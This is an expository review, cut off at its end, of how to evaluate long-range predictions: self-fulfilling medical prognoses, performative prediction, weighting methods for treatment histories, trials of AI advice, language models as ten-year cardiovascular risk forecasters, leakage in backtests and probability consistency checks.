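Even a complete set of ten-year outcomes can mislead if people acted on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly tells 1,000 people that each has a 20% risk of a heart attack over the next ten years without treatment. Half of them start a drug that cuts their risk by a quarter, to 15%. The untreated half then have 100 heart attacks and the treated half have 75, for a total of 175 instead of the predicted 200. The O:E ratio is 0.875, and anyone who didn't know about the drug would conclude that the model overestimates risk.

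This is treatment drop-in caused by the prediction itself. The prediction was self-defeating because it made the outcome it predicted less likely. A more persuasive warning would have made the model look worse, and if everyone had taken the drug, the ratio would have been 0.75. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody observes what would have happened to the treated people without the treatment.

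### Gloomy predictions that come true

A prediction is self-fulfilling if it makes its own outcome more likely. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses this problem in the care of coma patients. Doctors predict a poor outcome, withdraw life support because of the prediction, and the patient dies. The prediction then counts as correct even if the patient would otherwise have recovered. Some of these patients would have died anyway, but *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that their cases also make it harder to learn, because the prediction still affected how they died.

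A fixed rule can make such a mistake permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If people who have had a stem-cell transplant fall below the cut-off, they lose a treatment that might have saved them, and fewer of them survive. If ECMO later improved enough to help them, the hospital wouldn't find out, because none of them would be receiving it.

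The usual accuracy measures can miss this kind of harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. It treats only those with the best chance of surviving six months, which its model predicts from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they get the radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so the hospital is treating the wrong patients. The table adds invented numbers for 100 patients in each group.

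| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, yet the AUC rises because the two groups now differ more in survival. A calibration check would reveal a problem, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But if the hospital then recalibrated the model, the prediction would fall to 20%, and withholding treatment from these patients would seem even more reasonable.

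van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC indicates harm. They assumed that there are two groups of patients, that doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

| Whom doctors treat under the new policy | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
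| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers a heart-risk score that leads doctors to start treating high-risk patients. If the treatment works, these patients' heart attack rate moves closer to everyone else's, so the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the score because its AUC fell would end a successful policy.

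The researchers also proved that if a model was calibrated on the old data and remains calibrated after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome. For a tool meant to prevent heart attacks, unchanged calibration is therefore a bad sign, unless something else, such as rising obesity, has cancelled out the benefit.

These results come from theory and simulations, not patient records. In the simulations, some policies were harmful although the AUC stayed stable or rose, even with treatment effects of ordinary size. The researchers criticise American and European drug regulators for planning to monitor mostly predictive performance, which can't show whether a policy is harmful.

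### Retraining on outcomes the model has influenced

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that affect their own outcomes. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the people and outcomes that result from using a model θ, and judge the model by its average error on those outcomes:

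PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the measure of error, such as the squared difference in a Brier score. Ordinary training keeps the outcomes fixed, but in this formula changing the model also changes the outcomes.

Developers usually respond to changing outcomes by retraining the model, and sometimes its predictions stop changing. Suppose that in the opening example, the share of people who take the drug is proportional to the risk they are told. The first model predicts 20%, half of them take the drug, and 17.5% have a heart attack. The retrained model predicts 17.5% for the next group, so only 44% take the drug and 17.8% have a heart attack. Further retraining leaves the prediction at about 17.8%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because it is the best model for the outcomes its predictions produce. But its prediction is still lower than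 a patient's risk without the drug, which is 20%.

With a strict treatment threshold, retraining may never settle. Suppose a group of women have a 12% risk of a heart attack without a statin and a 9% risk with one, and doctors treat anyone at 10% or above. If the model predicts 12%, all the women get the drug and 9% have a heart attack. The retrained model predicts 9%, so none of the next group get the drug, 12% have a heart attack, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions and a small change in the model has a small enough effect on outcomes. A threshold breaks the second condition, since moving a prediction from 9.9% to 10% switches a woman from no statin to a statin.

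The model with the smallest error may not be the stable one. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening when the prediction is 50%, and each extra point in the prediction raises the real chance by a tenth of a point. A prediction of 72.2% is stable, because the real chance is then also 72.2%. But predicting 75% gives a slightly better expected Brier score, 0.2000 instead of 0.2006, although the real chance is only 72.5%. The exaggerated prediction scores better because it makes the event more certain and therefore easier to predict. If the event were a heart attack, choosing the model with the better score would mean choosing the one that causes more heart attacks.

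*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however strongly predictions affect outcomes, but also that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. In the threshold example, a model could give a random two-thirds of the women a risk just above 10% and the others a risk just below it. Overall, 10% would have a heart attack, as predicted, but a third of the women would not get the drug, for no medical reason.

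According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the field looks for algorithms whose models work well on the outcomes those models bring about. This is difficult over a ten-year horizon, because each round of retraining on complete outcomes takes a decade. The 2020 theory also assumes that the same model leads to the same outcomes whenever it is used, which is unlikely if treatments improve in between.

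### Usual care and deliberate choices

A score such as QRISK3 predicts what will happen under usual care, and researchers can check that prediction against ordinary records. A woman deciding whether to take a drug wants to know what would happen to her if she took it and what would happen if she didn't, but researchers can observe only one of those outcomes.

An ordinary prediction model can wrongly suggest that a treatment raises a person's risk. Sperrin and colleagues give the example of Jane, an invented 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. Their ordinary model put her ten-year cardiovascular risk at 15.3% without blood-pressure drugs and 17.7% with them, because people who take the drugs tend to be at higher risk to begin with. When the researchers replaced this association with an estimate of the drugs' effect from published research, her estimated risk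 was 17.3% without the drugs and 12.8% with them.

### Weighting people by their treatment history

Untreated risk is hard to estimate from records when many patients start treatment partway through. Leaving those patients out biases the estimate, because doctors tend to treat people whose risk has risen. Adding later cholesterol readings to the model doesn't solve this, since nobody knows a new patient's future readings.

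A marginal structural model deals with this by giving more weight to untreated people who were likely to get treatment. Suppose 200 people look identical when they enter the data. Two years later, cholesterol has risen in half of them. Doctors start statins in 80 of the 100 people with raised cholesterol and in 20 of the other 100. Without statins, the risk of a heart attack from then on is 20% for people with raised cholesterol and 10% for the others.

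| Later cholesterol | People who stay off statins | Heart attacks among them | Chance of staying off statins | Weight | Weighted people | Weighted heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 20 | 4 | 20% | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| Not raised | 80 | 8 | 80% | 1.25 | 100 | 10 |

Of the 100 people who stay off statins, 12 have a heart attack, which suggests an untreated risk of 12%. After weighting, these 100 people represent the whole group of 200 and account for 30 heart attacks, or 15%. This is the rate that would have occurred if nobody had taken a statin.

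Pate and colleagues used this method on the English records to find out whether statins explained the fall in cardiovascular disease:

1. They recorded each patient's risk factors and statin use at ten points, six months apart.
2. They estimated how likely each patient's actual statin history was, given the patient's risk factors at entry and afterwards.
3. They gave greater weight to patients with unlikely histories.
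4. They fitted a risk model to the weighted patients, using facts known at entry and whether the patient had started a statin.
5. They used the model to predict everyone's five-year risk with statin use set to "never".

The weights in the table are simple inverses and can become very large. Pate and colleagues used a more stable version:

weight = P(statin history | facts at entry) / P(statin history | facts at entry and later)

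If later facts had no effect on who got a statin, the two probabilities would be equal and everyone would have a weight of 1.

Statins explained very little of the fall in disease. The researchers fitted the model with and without each patient's entry date, which reflects this fall. If statins had caused all of it, adding the date to a model that already accounted for statin use would not have changed the predictions. But adding it lowered the average predicted risk of patients who joined from 2010 onwards by 33.2% in women, from 1.287% to 0.859%, and by 32.7% in men, from 1.941% to 1.307%. Without the adjustment for statins, the reductions were only slightly larger, at 35.7% in women and 33.3% in men.

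Simple arithmetic supports this. Only about 1–2% of patients started a statin each year, so at most about 10% did so within five years. If the drug cut their risk by a quarter from the first day, the average risk across all patients would fall by only 2.5%, or somewhat more if those who started were at higher risk than the rest.

The method assumes that the records contain everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Feng and colleagues give examples of how this assumption can fail, such as a doctor acting on an impression of frailty that never entered the record. Suppose doctors avoided giving statins to frail patients. The 20 untreated people with raised cholesterol would then be frailer than the 80 treated ones and might have more heart attacks. The method would count each of those heart attacks five times. Researchers couldn't detect this error from the records,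 which don't show who was frail.

The method also needs some treated and some untreated people of every kind. For example, if a hospital always starts dialysis above a certain blood reading, it has no untreated patients above that level to weight.

Pate and colleagues could make one partial check of their model, against randomized trials. The model estimated that starting a statin reduced the rate of cardiovascular events by about 20–30%, which agrees reasonably well with the tr
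ials. This is some evidence against large unmeasured differences between treated and untreated patients, which would probably have distorted the estimate, though two errors could also have cancelled out.

### Predicting the effect of several treatments

Doctors may want to compare a statin with weight loss, or with both together, and repeat the comparison at later visits. Sperrin and colleagues built a model for this in 2026, using English general-practice records linked to hospital and death records from 2005 to March 2020. They developed the model on half of a random sample of 2 million women and 2 million men, with a median age of about 35, and tested it on the other half. The records had large gaps, and 83% of patients had no reading for non-HDL cholesterol, the type the model used.

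The model has two parts. An ordinary risk model gives the patient's risk at her first visit, assuming she continues her current treatment. A second part adjusts the risk for changes in blood pressure, weight and cholesterol, using effects from published trials and reviews. For example, each extra point of blood pressure multiplies the rate of cardiovascular events by 1.025, so a 20-point reduction divides the rate by 1.025²⁰, or about 1.64.

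| Jane's situation | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|
| No change | 16.9% |
| Diet that lowers her body mass index from 30 to 25 | 15.2% |
| Drugs that lower her blood pressure to 130 | 13.5% |
| Statin | 12.6% |
| Drugs that lower her blood pressure to 120 | 10.7% |
| Healthy levels of all three risk factors | 6.2% |

On the held-out half, the predicted ten-year risks differed from the observed risks by only about 0.1 percentage points on average, and the c-statistic was 0.87. But many patients started or stopped treatment, so the researchers had to calculate when each would have had an event if treatment had stayed the same. They used the same treatment effects that they had built into the model, so the result shows that the model predicts well if those effects are right, but doesn't test whether they are.

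The researchers also tried a more independent check. They stopped counting patients once their treatment changed and gave more weight to similar patients whose treatment hadn't changed, much as in a marginal structural model. This time, the predictions were consistently off in the same direction for women and men. But the check was unreliable, because a few patients had enormous weights and the same approach produced some treatment effects in the wrong direction. The researchers conclude that such models remain difficult to test without circular reasoning. A doctor can reasonably use Jane's figures to compare her options, but there is much less evidence for the 6.2% than for the 16.9%.

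### Why advice needs a comparison group

If an AI system advises 1,000 people to change their diet and 8% of them have a heart attack within ten years, that figure alone doesn't show whether the advice was good. Without the advice, the figure might have been 10%, or 6%. Comparing the people who followed the advice with those who ignored it doesn't help much, because people who follow health advice may also smoke less and see their doctor more often.

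A randomized trial solves this problem by using chance to decide who is offered the advice. Researchers then compare everyone who was offered it, including people who ignored it, with everyone who wasn't. The result is an average effect, so it can't show which individuals benefited.

The same design can test a risk prediction. Researchers calculate everyone's risk but tell only half of the participants. Outcomes in the other half show whether the prediction was right under usual care, and the difference between the halves shows the effect of telling people their risk. In the opening example, if everyone who wasn't told stayed untreated, 20% of them would have a heart attack, compared with 17.5% of those who were told.

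For models that doctors use, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomizing the doctors instead of the patients. If patients were randomized, a doctor who has learned from the model might also change how she treats those in the comparison group.

These trials have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in ten-year risk from 10% to 9%, researchers would need about 13,500 people in each group, even if nobody dropped out.

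### A ten-year trial of screening and counselling

Inter99, a Danish trial that began in 1999–2001, had the size and follow-up needed to test advice. *Effect of general health screening and lifestyle counselling on incidence of diabetes* (Lau, Pisinger and colleagues, 2016) reports that researchers assigned 59,616 people aged 30 to 60 either to be offered a five-year programme of screening and lifestyle counselling (11,629 people) or to a comparison group (47,987 people).

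The programme screened people for their risk of heart disease, tailored advice to each person and repeated the counselling over five years. *Effect of screening and lifestyle counselling on incidence of ischaemic heart disease* (2014) reports that the programme had no effect on heart disease, stroke or deaths after ten years.

| Outcome after ten years | Offered the programme, relative to the comparison group | 95% interval |
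|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.98 | 0.87–1.11 |
| Heart disease or stroke | 1.01 | 0.93–1.09 |
| Death from any cause | 1.00 | 0.91–1.09 |

The intervals are consistent with a small benefit. If 10% of the comparison group had heart disease or a stroke, the programme could have prevented up to about 7 cases per 1,000 people. The trial also measured the effect of offering the programme to a whole population, so it could have missed a larger benefit among the people who took part fully. Still, without the comparison group, the organisers could easily have credited the programme with any general decline in heart disease, because personal risk assessment and years of tailored advice sound as if they should work.

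Inter99 tested a whole programme, so it can't isolate the effect of telling people their risk. The systematic review *Impact of provision of cardiovascular disease risk estimates* accepted only studies in which the risk estimate was the sole difference between the groups. It also excluded studies that only gave doctors or patients a way to calculate the risk, since they might never have used it.

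The choice of outcome also matters. *Effect of using cardiovascular risk scoring in routine risk assessment* (Studziński, Tomasik and colleagues, 2019) looked at prescribing, risk factors, health outcomes and adverse effects. A risk score could lead doctors to prescribe more statins and lower average cholesterol slightly, yet prevent too few heart attacks for a trial to detect. A trial that measured only prescriptions or cholesterol would rely on a surrogate outcome.

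### Trials of AI advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger trials of personal advice from a chatbot, run by the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers recruited 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK, for a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies and interests. The researchers contacted everyone again two to three weeks later, and about 95% responded.

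Of the people who discussed a problem, 75.6% said they followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the comparison group, who also received some suggestions. People were almost as willing to act when the stakes were higher, with over 60% following advice that an automated grader rated as high or very high stakes. The share who followed the chatbot's advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when it had access to personal information about the user.

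Following the advice didn't make people measurably better off. Those who discussed a problem had lower well-being for a short time afterwards, and at the follow-up they were doing no better or worse than the comparison group. All of this is self-reported. The comparison group also used a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how AI advice compares with a friend's advice or with none. The follow-up after two or three weeks could show whether someone had applied for a new job, but it came far too early to show whether changing careers was wise.

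In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some, the model had a summary of their earlier conversations or of their answers to a survey about their lives. Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, more than this personal information did. Every group talked to a model, so the trial can't show how people would have fared without one. It also mainly measured their attitudes and behaviour towards AI.

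*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, they asked participants whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They found that emotional support from AI changed these preferences even in people who hadn't chosen it. If the change lasted for years, it could affect friendships and marriages, but a survey after 28 days can't show whether this happens.

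*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports on a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot. Of the 87 people who started, 81 finished. Participants logged their meals daily and answered weekly questions about their emotions. A trial of this size and length can show whether people eat differently, but not whether they live longer. Even if each participant had a 10% ten-year risk of a heart attack, spread evenly over the decade, the expected number of heart attacks in the whole group during the trial would be only about 0.1.

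The longest of these four trials covered a little over 1% of a decade. In that time, researchers can find out whether people take an AI's advice and how they feel soon afterwards, but not how the advice works out over ten years. People may later abandon a diet, and a career change that looked like a mistake in the first month may turn out well.

Small trials can also miss effects that appear only when many people get the same advice. Perdomo and colleagues mention traffic forecasts, which change traffic as drivers respond to them. Career advice could work similarly. If a chatbot advises 1,000 people to retrain as electricians, they may all earn more, but if it advises 10 million to do so, many may struggle to find work.

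## Language models as long-range forecasters

People can ask a chatbot for a risk figure as well as advice, and researchers can test these figures on people whose ten-year outcomes are already known. Han, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in *Evaluation of GPT-4 for 10-year cardiovascular risk prediction*. They turned the records of 47,468 UK Biobank participants into short descriptions of facts such as age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, and asked GPT-4 for each person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease.

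GPT-4 ranked people almost as well as two established formulas. Its AUC was 0.725, compared with 0.728 for the Framingham score and 0.733 for the Pooled Cohort Equations, the American score that PREVENT later replaced. All three did worse among 5,718 people in a Korean study, with AUCs of 0.664, 0.675 and 0.674. The researchers excluded 3,437 participants who had no ten-year follow-up, so that result covers only people who stayed in the study.

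GPT-4's risks were much too high, however. The table groups the UK participants by the risk GPT-4 gave them.

| GPT-4's risk | People | GPT-4's median risk | Median risk under the Pooled Cohort Equations | Had a major cardiovascular event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 15,910 | 2.9% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 10–20% | 10,290 | 15.6% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Over 20% | 21,268 | 27.3% | 12.1% | 11.2% |

Everyone in the middle group had a predicted risk of at least 10%, so GPT-4 predicted at least 1,029 events in this group, but only 508 happened. Some of the excess may come from the prompt's wording, since "cardiovascular disease" can cover more conditions than the major events the researchers counted. Even so, a doctor who used GPT-4's figures with the 10% threshold would have offered statins to two-thirds of the participants.

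The AUC fell only to 0.722 when the researchers left out the cholesterol results, and it was 0.715 when they left out blood pressure and body mass index. They interpret this as a sign that GPT-4 predicts well despite missing data. It could also mean that GPT-4 ranked people mostly by age and sex. Comparing these results with predictions based on age and sex alone would show whether it did.

### Calculating a known score

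GPT-4's risk estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with those from the Pooled Cohort Equations, so it may partly have been imitating published formulas. Calculating a known score is a different task from forecasting an outcome, and a model that reproduces a score perfectly will make the same errors as the score.

Early chatbots did badly even at calculating existing risk scores. In a 2023 test on invented patients, ChatGPT's risk estimates were consistently lower than the true Pooled Cohort scores and correlated with them at only 0.46. Its estimates for the same 100 patients also differed significantly across five rounds.

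*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) describes a newer test in which eleven models read 30 invented case descriptions in English and Portuguese. The models had to find the risk factors in the text, calculate the European ten-year score SCORE2 where it applied, and put each patient in one of three risk categories. A committee of three cardiologists set the correct answers.

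The models found the risk factors almost perfectly but often assigned the wrong risk category. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.69 for agreement with the committee, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Ten of the eleven models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it. Agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 when the researchers used ordinary software to calculate SCORE2 from the risk factors each model had found. Most of the error was therefore in the arithmetic, which a model can avoid by running the published formula as code.

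Eight clinicians working individually scored 0.52 on average. With only 30 cases, the 95% intervals for GPT-4o and the clinicians overlap widely. The patients were invented and have no outcomes, so the test can't show how well any of these models would predict a heart attack.

### Training on people's records

Some developers train a language model further on real histories. In *Adaptable Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction from Heterogeneous Data using Large Language Models* (2025), Lübeck, Wildberger and colleagues did this with a small open model and about 467,000 UK Biobank records. The resulting model, AdaCVD, predicts whether a person will develop cardiovascular disease within ten years.

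| Predictor | Information used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Small open models without the extra training | Standard risk factors | 0.616 |
| PREVENT | Standard risk factors | 0.727 |
| Boosted decision trees | Standard risk factors | 0.738 |
| AdaCVD | Standard risk factors | 0.738 |
| AdaCVD | Everything available, including medical history and genetic risk | 0.774 |

AdaCVD's predicted risks also matched the observed rates well, unlike GPT-4's. With the same information, though, it ranked people by risk no better than decision trees, an older method that needs less computing power. AdaCVD's main advantage is that it can work from clinical notes and incomplete records. The comparison with PREVENT is biased in AdaCVD's favour, because AdaCVD was trained on UK Biobank participants and PREVENT was not.

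The AUCs of AdaCVD and GPT-4 aren't comparable, even though both come from UK Biobank data. The Pooled Cohort Equations had an AUC of 0.733 in Han and colleagues' GPT-4 study but 0.660 in the AdaCVD study, so the two teams probably differed in whom they included or what they counted as an event.

In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-billion-parameter language model to predict events in people's lives, using the histories of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey. Each history lists events such as a degree, a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis, with the person's age at each one. The researchers cut histories off at a random point and had the model predict the next event.

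| Next event | LifeSentence | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct event | 61.6% | 58.2% |
| Correct event and age | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Deaths correctly predicted | 29.8% | 10.3% |

Most of the gain was in timing, since the older method, again based on decision trees, named the right event nearly as often. In the Dutch births contest, a language model did no better than decision trees. When LifeSentence missed a death, it nearly always predicted a diagnosis instead, a reasonable mistake because illness often comes before death.

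The researchers also asked for a prediction of the rest of each person's recorded life, an average of 23 years. The kinds of event in the predicted and real histories had an overlap of 0.627, where 1 means both contain exactly the same kinds. That is impressive over such a long period, but many people marry, change jobs and retire, so a typical life story would also score well above zero. These tests score the predicted story but don't check the probability of any event in it.

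### Three kinds of leakage

Tests on past outcomes are weaker evidence for language models than for risk scores. QRISK3's developers knew exactly which records they had used to build it. A language model learns from an enormous amount of often undisclosed text, much of which may date from after the supposed prediction. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this leakage of later information through training from leakage through what a model receives when it makes a forecast, such as search results.

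Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give examples of how backtests go wrong:

- **Later documents.** They searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and restricted the results to January–September 2024. One result, supposedly from January, highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.
- **Logic.** In 2021, someone could sensibly have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" couldn't yet be confirmed.
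- **Skewed questions.** When researchers write questions from old news reports, they mostly ask about things that happened. One set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so the question itself suggests the answer.

The second kind of leakage revealed the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test and at least 10% in another. In the set with the Detroit question, even weak classifiers were over 80% accurate on the yes-or-no questions.

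*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not reproduce real ignorance of later events.

### Measuring leakage and adjusting the score

The usual check for leakage compares a model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training text ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions whose answers came after the cutoff, so no model could have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions and would have failed the check. A model has more relevant knowledge about the weeks just after its cutoff than about the following year, and this legitimate advantage looks like leakage.

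Even a small amount of leakage can improve a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls a forecast part of the way towards the real outcome:

P = (1 − w) × P₀ + w × Y

P₀ is the forecast the model would have made without the leak, Y is the outcome (0 or 1), and w is the fraction of the distance from P₀ to Y that the leak moves the forecast. The leak removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error. For example, if the model would have given a 12% risk to a man who has a heart attack, its squared error without the leak would be 0.88², or 0.774. If w is one half, the leak raises the forecast to 56% and reduces the error to 0.194, a drop of 75%.

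To measure leakage, researchers need to compare the backtest with something outside it. They can look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, or use a control model whose training ended before any of the answers were known. In an invented example, the tested model has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the control scores 0.19 and 0.21 on the same questions. The later questions were apparently harder by 0.02, so leakage accounts for the other 0.03 of the tested model's 0.05 difference. Adding that 0.03 back gives an adjusted score of 0.18 on the earlier questions. This works only if the tested model, without leakage, would lose accuracy over time at the same rate as the control.

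Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by deliberately leaking answers to a model. They trained two copies of the model on the same text, but one copy also saw documents stating the answers to forecasting questions. One such document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The methods detected the leak and found nothing comparable in the other copy.

Among current-generation models, only GPT-5.5 showed a clear sign of leakage. Its advantage over forecasts that related models had made in real time fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. The other models showed no significant leakage, but the tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more, which is large when many Brier scores are between 0.15 and 0.25.

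### Replaying the past from a frozen archive

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) prevents leakage through search by giving models a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, each with its exact time. For every question, the system blocks anything written after the chosen prediction date. To limit leakage through training, the researchers used nine open models, all older than the events in question.

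The models forecast the outcomes of 216 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, first from memory alone and then with the archive. The archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B had the best result, with its score falling from 0.234 to 0.179. Without the archive, it did only slightly better than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25.

The archive made the models' forecasts worse on entertainment questions, which were mostly about whether a song would reach number one. Few songs do, but fans' excitement led models to predict that a particular song would.

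The way the researchers chose questions probably exaggerates the archive's benefit. They kept only questions for which an automated search had found strong evidence in the posts, and the search scored evidence by how well it supported the actual outcome. The typical forecast was also made only 23 days ahead, so the results provide little evidence about ten-year predictions.

### How ten-year health predictions leak

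A language model can gain an unfair advantage in a health backtest without seeing any participant's record. UK Biobank participants joined between 2006 and 2010, and their ten-year outcomes were complete by 2020. Researchers have published many papers about those outcomes, and a model trained on the papers could have learned how common heart disease became in the group and which early measurements predicted it.

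In the earlier example of falling heart attack rates, a model that learned from people who joined in 2000 predicted 10% for those who joined in 2010, but the real figure was 6.6%. A forecaster in January 2010 could easily have made the same mistake, but a language model trained on papers from the 2020s could predict 6.6%. It would not have later papers to draw on when forecasting from December 2026 to 2036, because nobody has written them yet.

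Removing names from the records wouldn't prevent this leakage, since the information is about the whole group. A frozen archive wouldn't either, because the information is already in the model. Looking for a jump at the cutoff is also unlikely to work, since papers about a group of patients appear gradually over many years. A control model trained only on text from before 2010 would be too limited to compare with a modern one.

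GPT-4 overestimated the risks by so much that it evidently made little use of the group's published event rates. But later research could still have improved its ranking, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside OpenAI knows what its training text contained.

### Checks that need no outcomes

Researchers can find some errors on the day a model makes its predictions, because probabilities have to obey certain rules:

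- A woman's ten-year risk of a first heart attack can't be lower than her five-year risk.
- Over ten years, she will have a heart attack first, die of something else first, or do neither. The three probabilities must add up to 100%.
- If her risk of a heart attack is 12%, her chance of avoiding one must be 88%, however the question is worded.
- If she has a 20% chance of developing diabetes, and a 15% chance of a heart attack if she does, her chance of both must be 3%.

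All the questions must make the same assumptions about treatment. The Kaplan-Meier figures for Swedish kidney patients, which added up to 120%, broke the second rule.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether models that break fewer consistency rules also make better forecasts. They applied ten rules to forecasters built on eight language models. They measured each violation by the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against the model's probabilities. A set of answers failed if the violation was at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%.

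The table shows the failure rate of o1-mini, an early reasoning model, on questions from forecasting websites. It also shows how strongly each type of violation correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the check predicts accuracy perfectly.

| Rule | o1-mini's failures | Correlation with Brier score, website questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
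|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording doesn't change the answer | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event is no likelier than something it implies | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| The chance of two events fits the chance of one given the other | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule about two events was a good guide to accuracy on both sets of questions, but the first rule was positively related to accuracy on one set and negatively on the other. Some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam were also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. All the questions were settled within a few months, but the researchers have released another 900 about events up to 2028, which will test whether consistency is related to accuracy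 several years ahead.

Newer models still break the rules of probability. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points above or below 100%.

Asking the same question several times is another simple check. If a model gives the woman 9% on Monday and 12% on Tuesday, its answers fall on opposite sides of the statin threshold. Averaging many answers helps. Yuan and colleagues improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 6.6% by averaging ten. Developers can also lower a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's wording. In Han and colleagues' study, this made GPT-4's risk estimates more repeatable, but they bunched around a few values and no longer distinguished well between similar patients.

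### Consistent but wrong

A model can pass all the simple checks and still be badly wrong. Suppose that among 1,000 similar people, 120 have a heart attack first, 40 die of something else first and 840 do neither. A model that predicts 30%, 10% and 60% for these outcomes has figures that add up to 100%. If it also predicts 14% for a heart attack within five years and gives the same answers every time, it passes all the simple checks. But it predicts 300 heart attacks when 120 happen, an O:E ratio of 0.4. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question also passes several of the checks.

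Fixing an inconsistency can make a correct prediction worse. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with an election, but it can also happen with health risks. If a model gives a man a 10% risk over five years and 8% over ten, changing both to 9% removes the contradiction. But if the true figures are 4% and 8%, the change makes a correct ten-year prediction wrong.

In experiments, one method that removed every measured inconsistency made GPT-5.1's Brier score 4% worse. Training a second model to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts worked better, removing 82–90% of the inconsistency and improving the Brier score by 9.3%. Inconsistency is therefore a useful sign that at least one prediction is wrong, but identifying which one requires other evidence.

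### Accuracy at longer horizons

Most evidence about how accuracy changes with the horizon comes from forecasts of world events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) avoids leakage by asking models about a simulated world. It used seven horizons, from 30 to 210 turns of the simulation, which don't correspond to any number of years in real life. The average Brier score was 0.205 at the shortest horizon, rose to 0.287 at the fifth and was 0.264 at the longest, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

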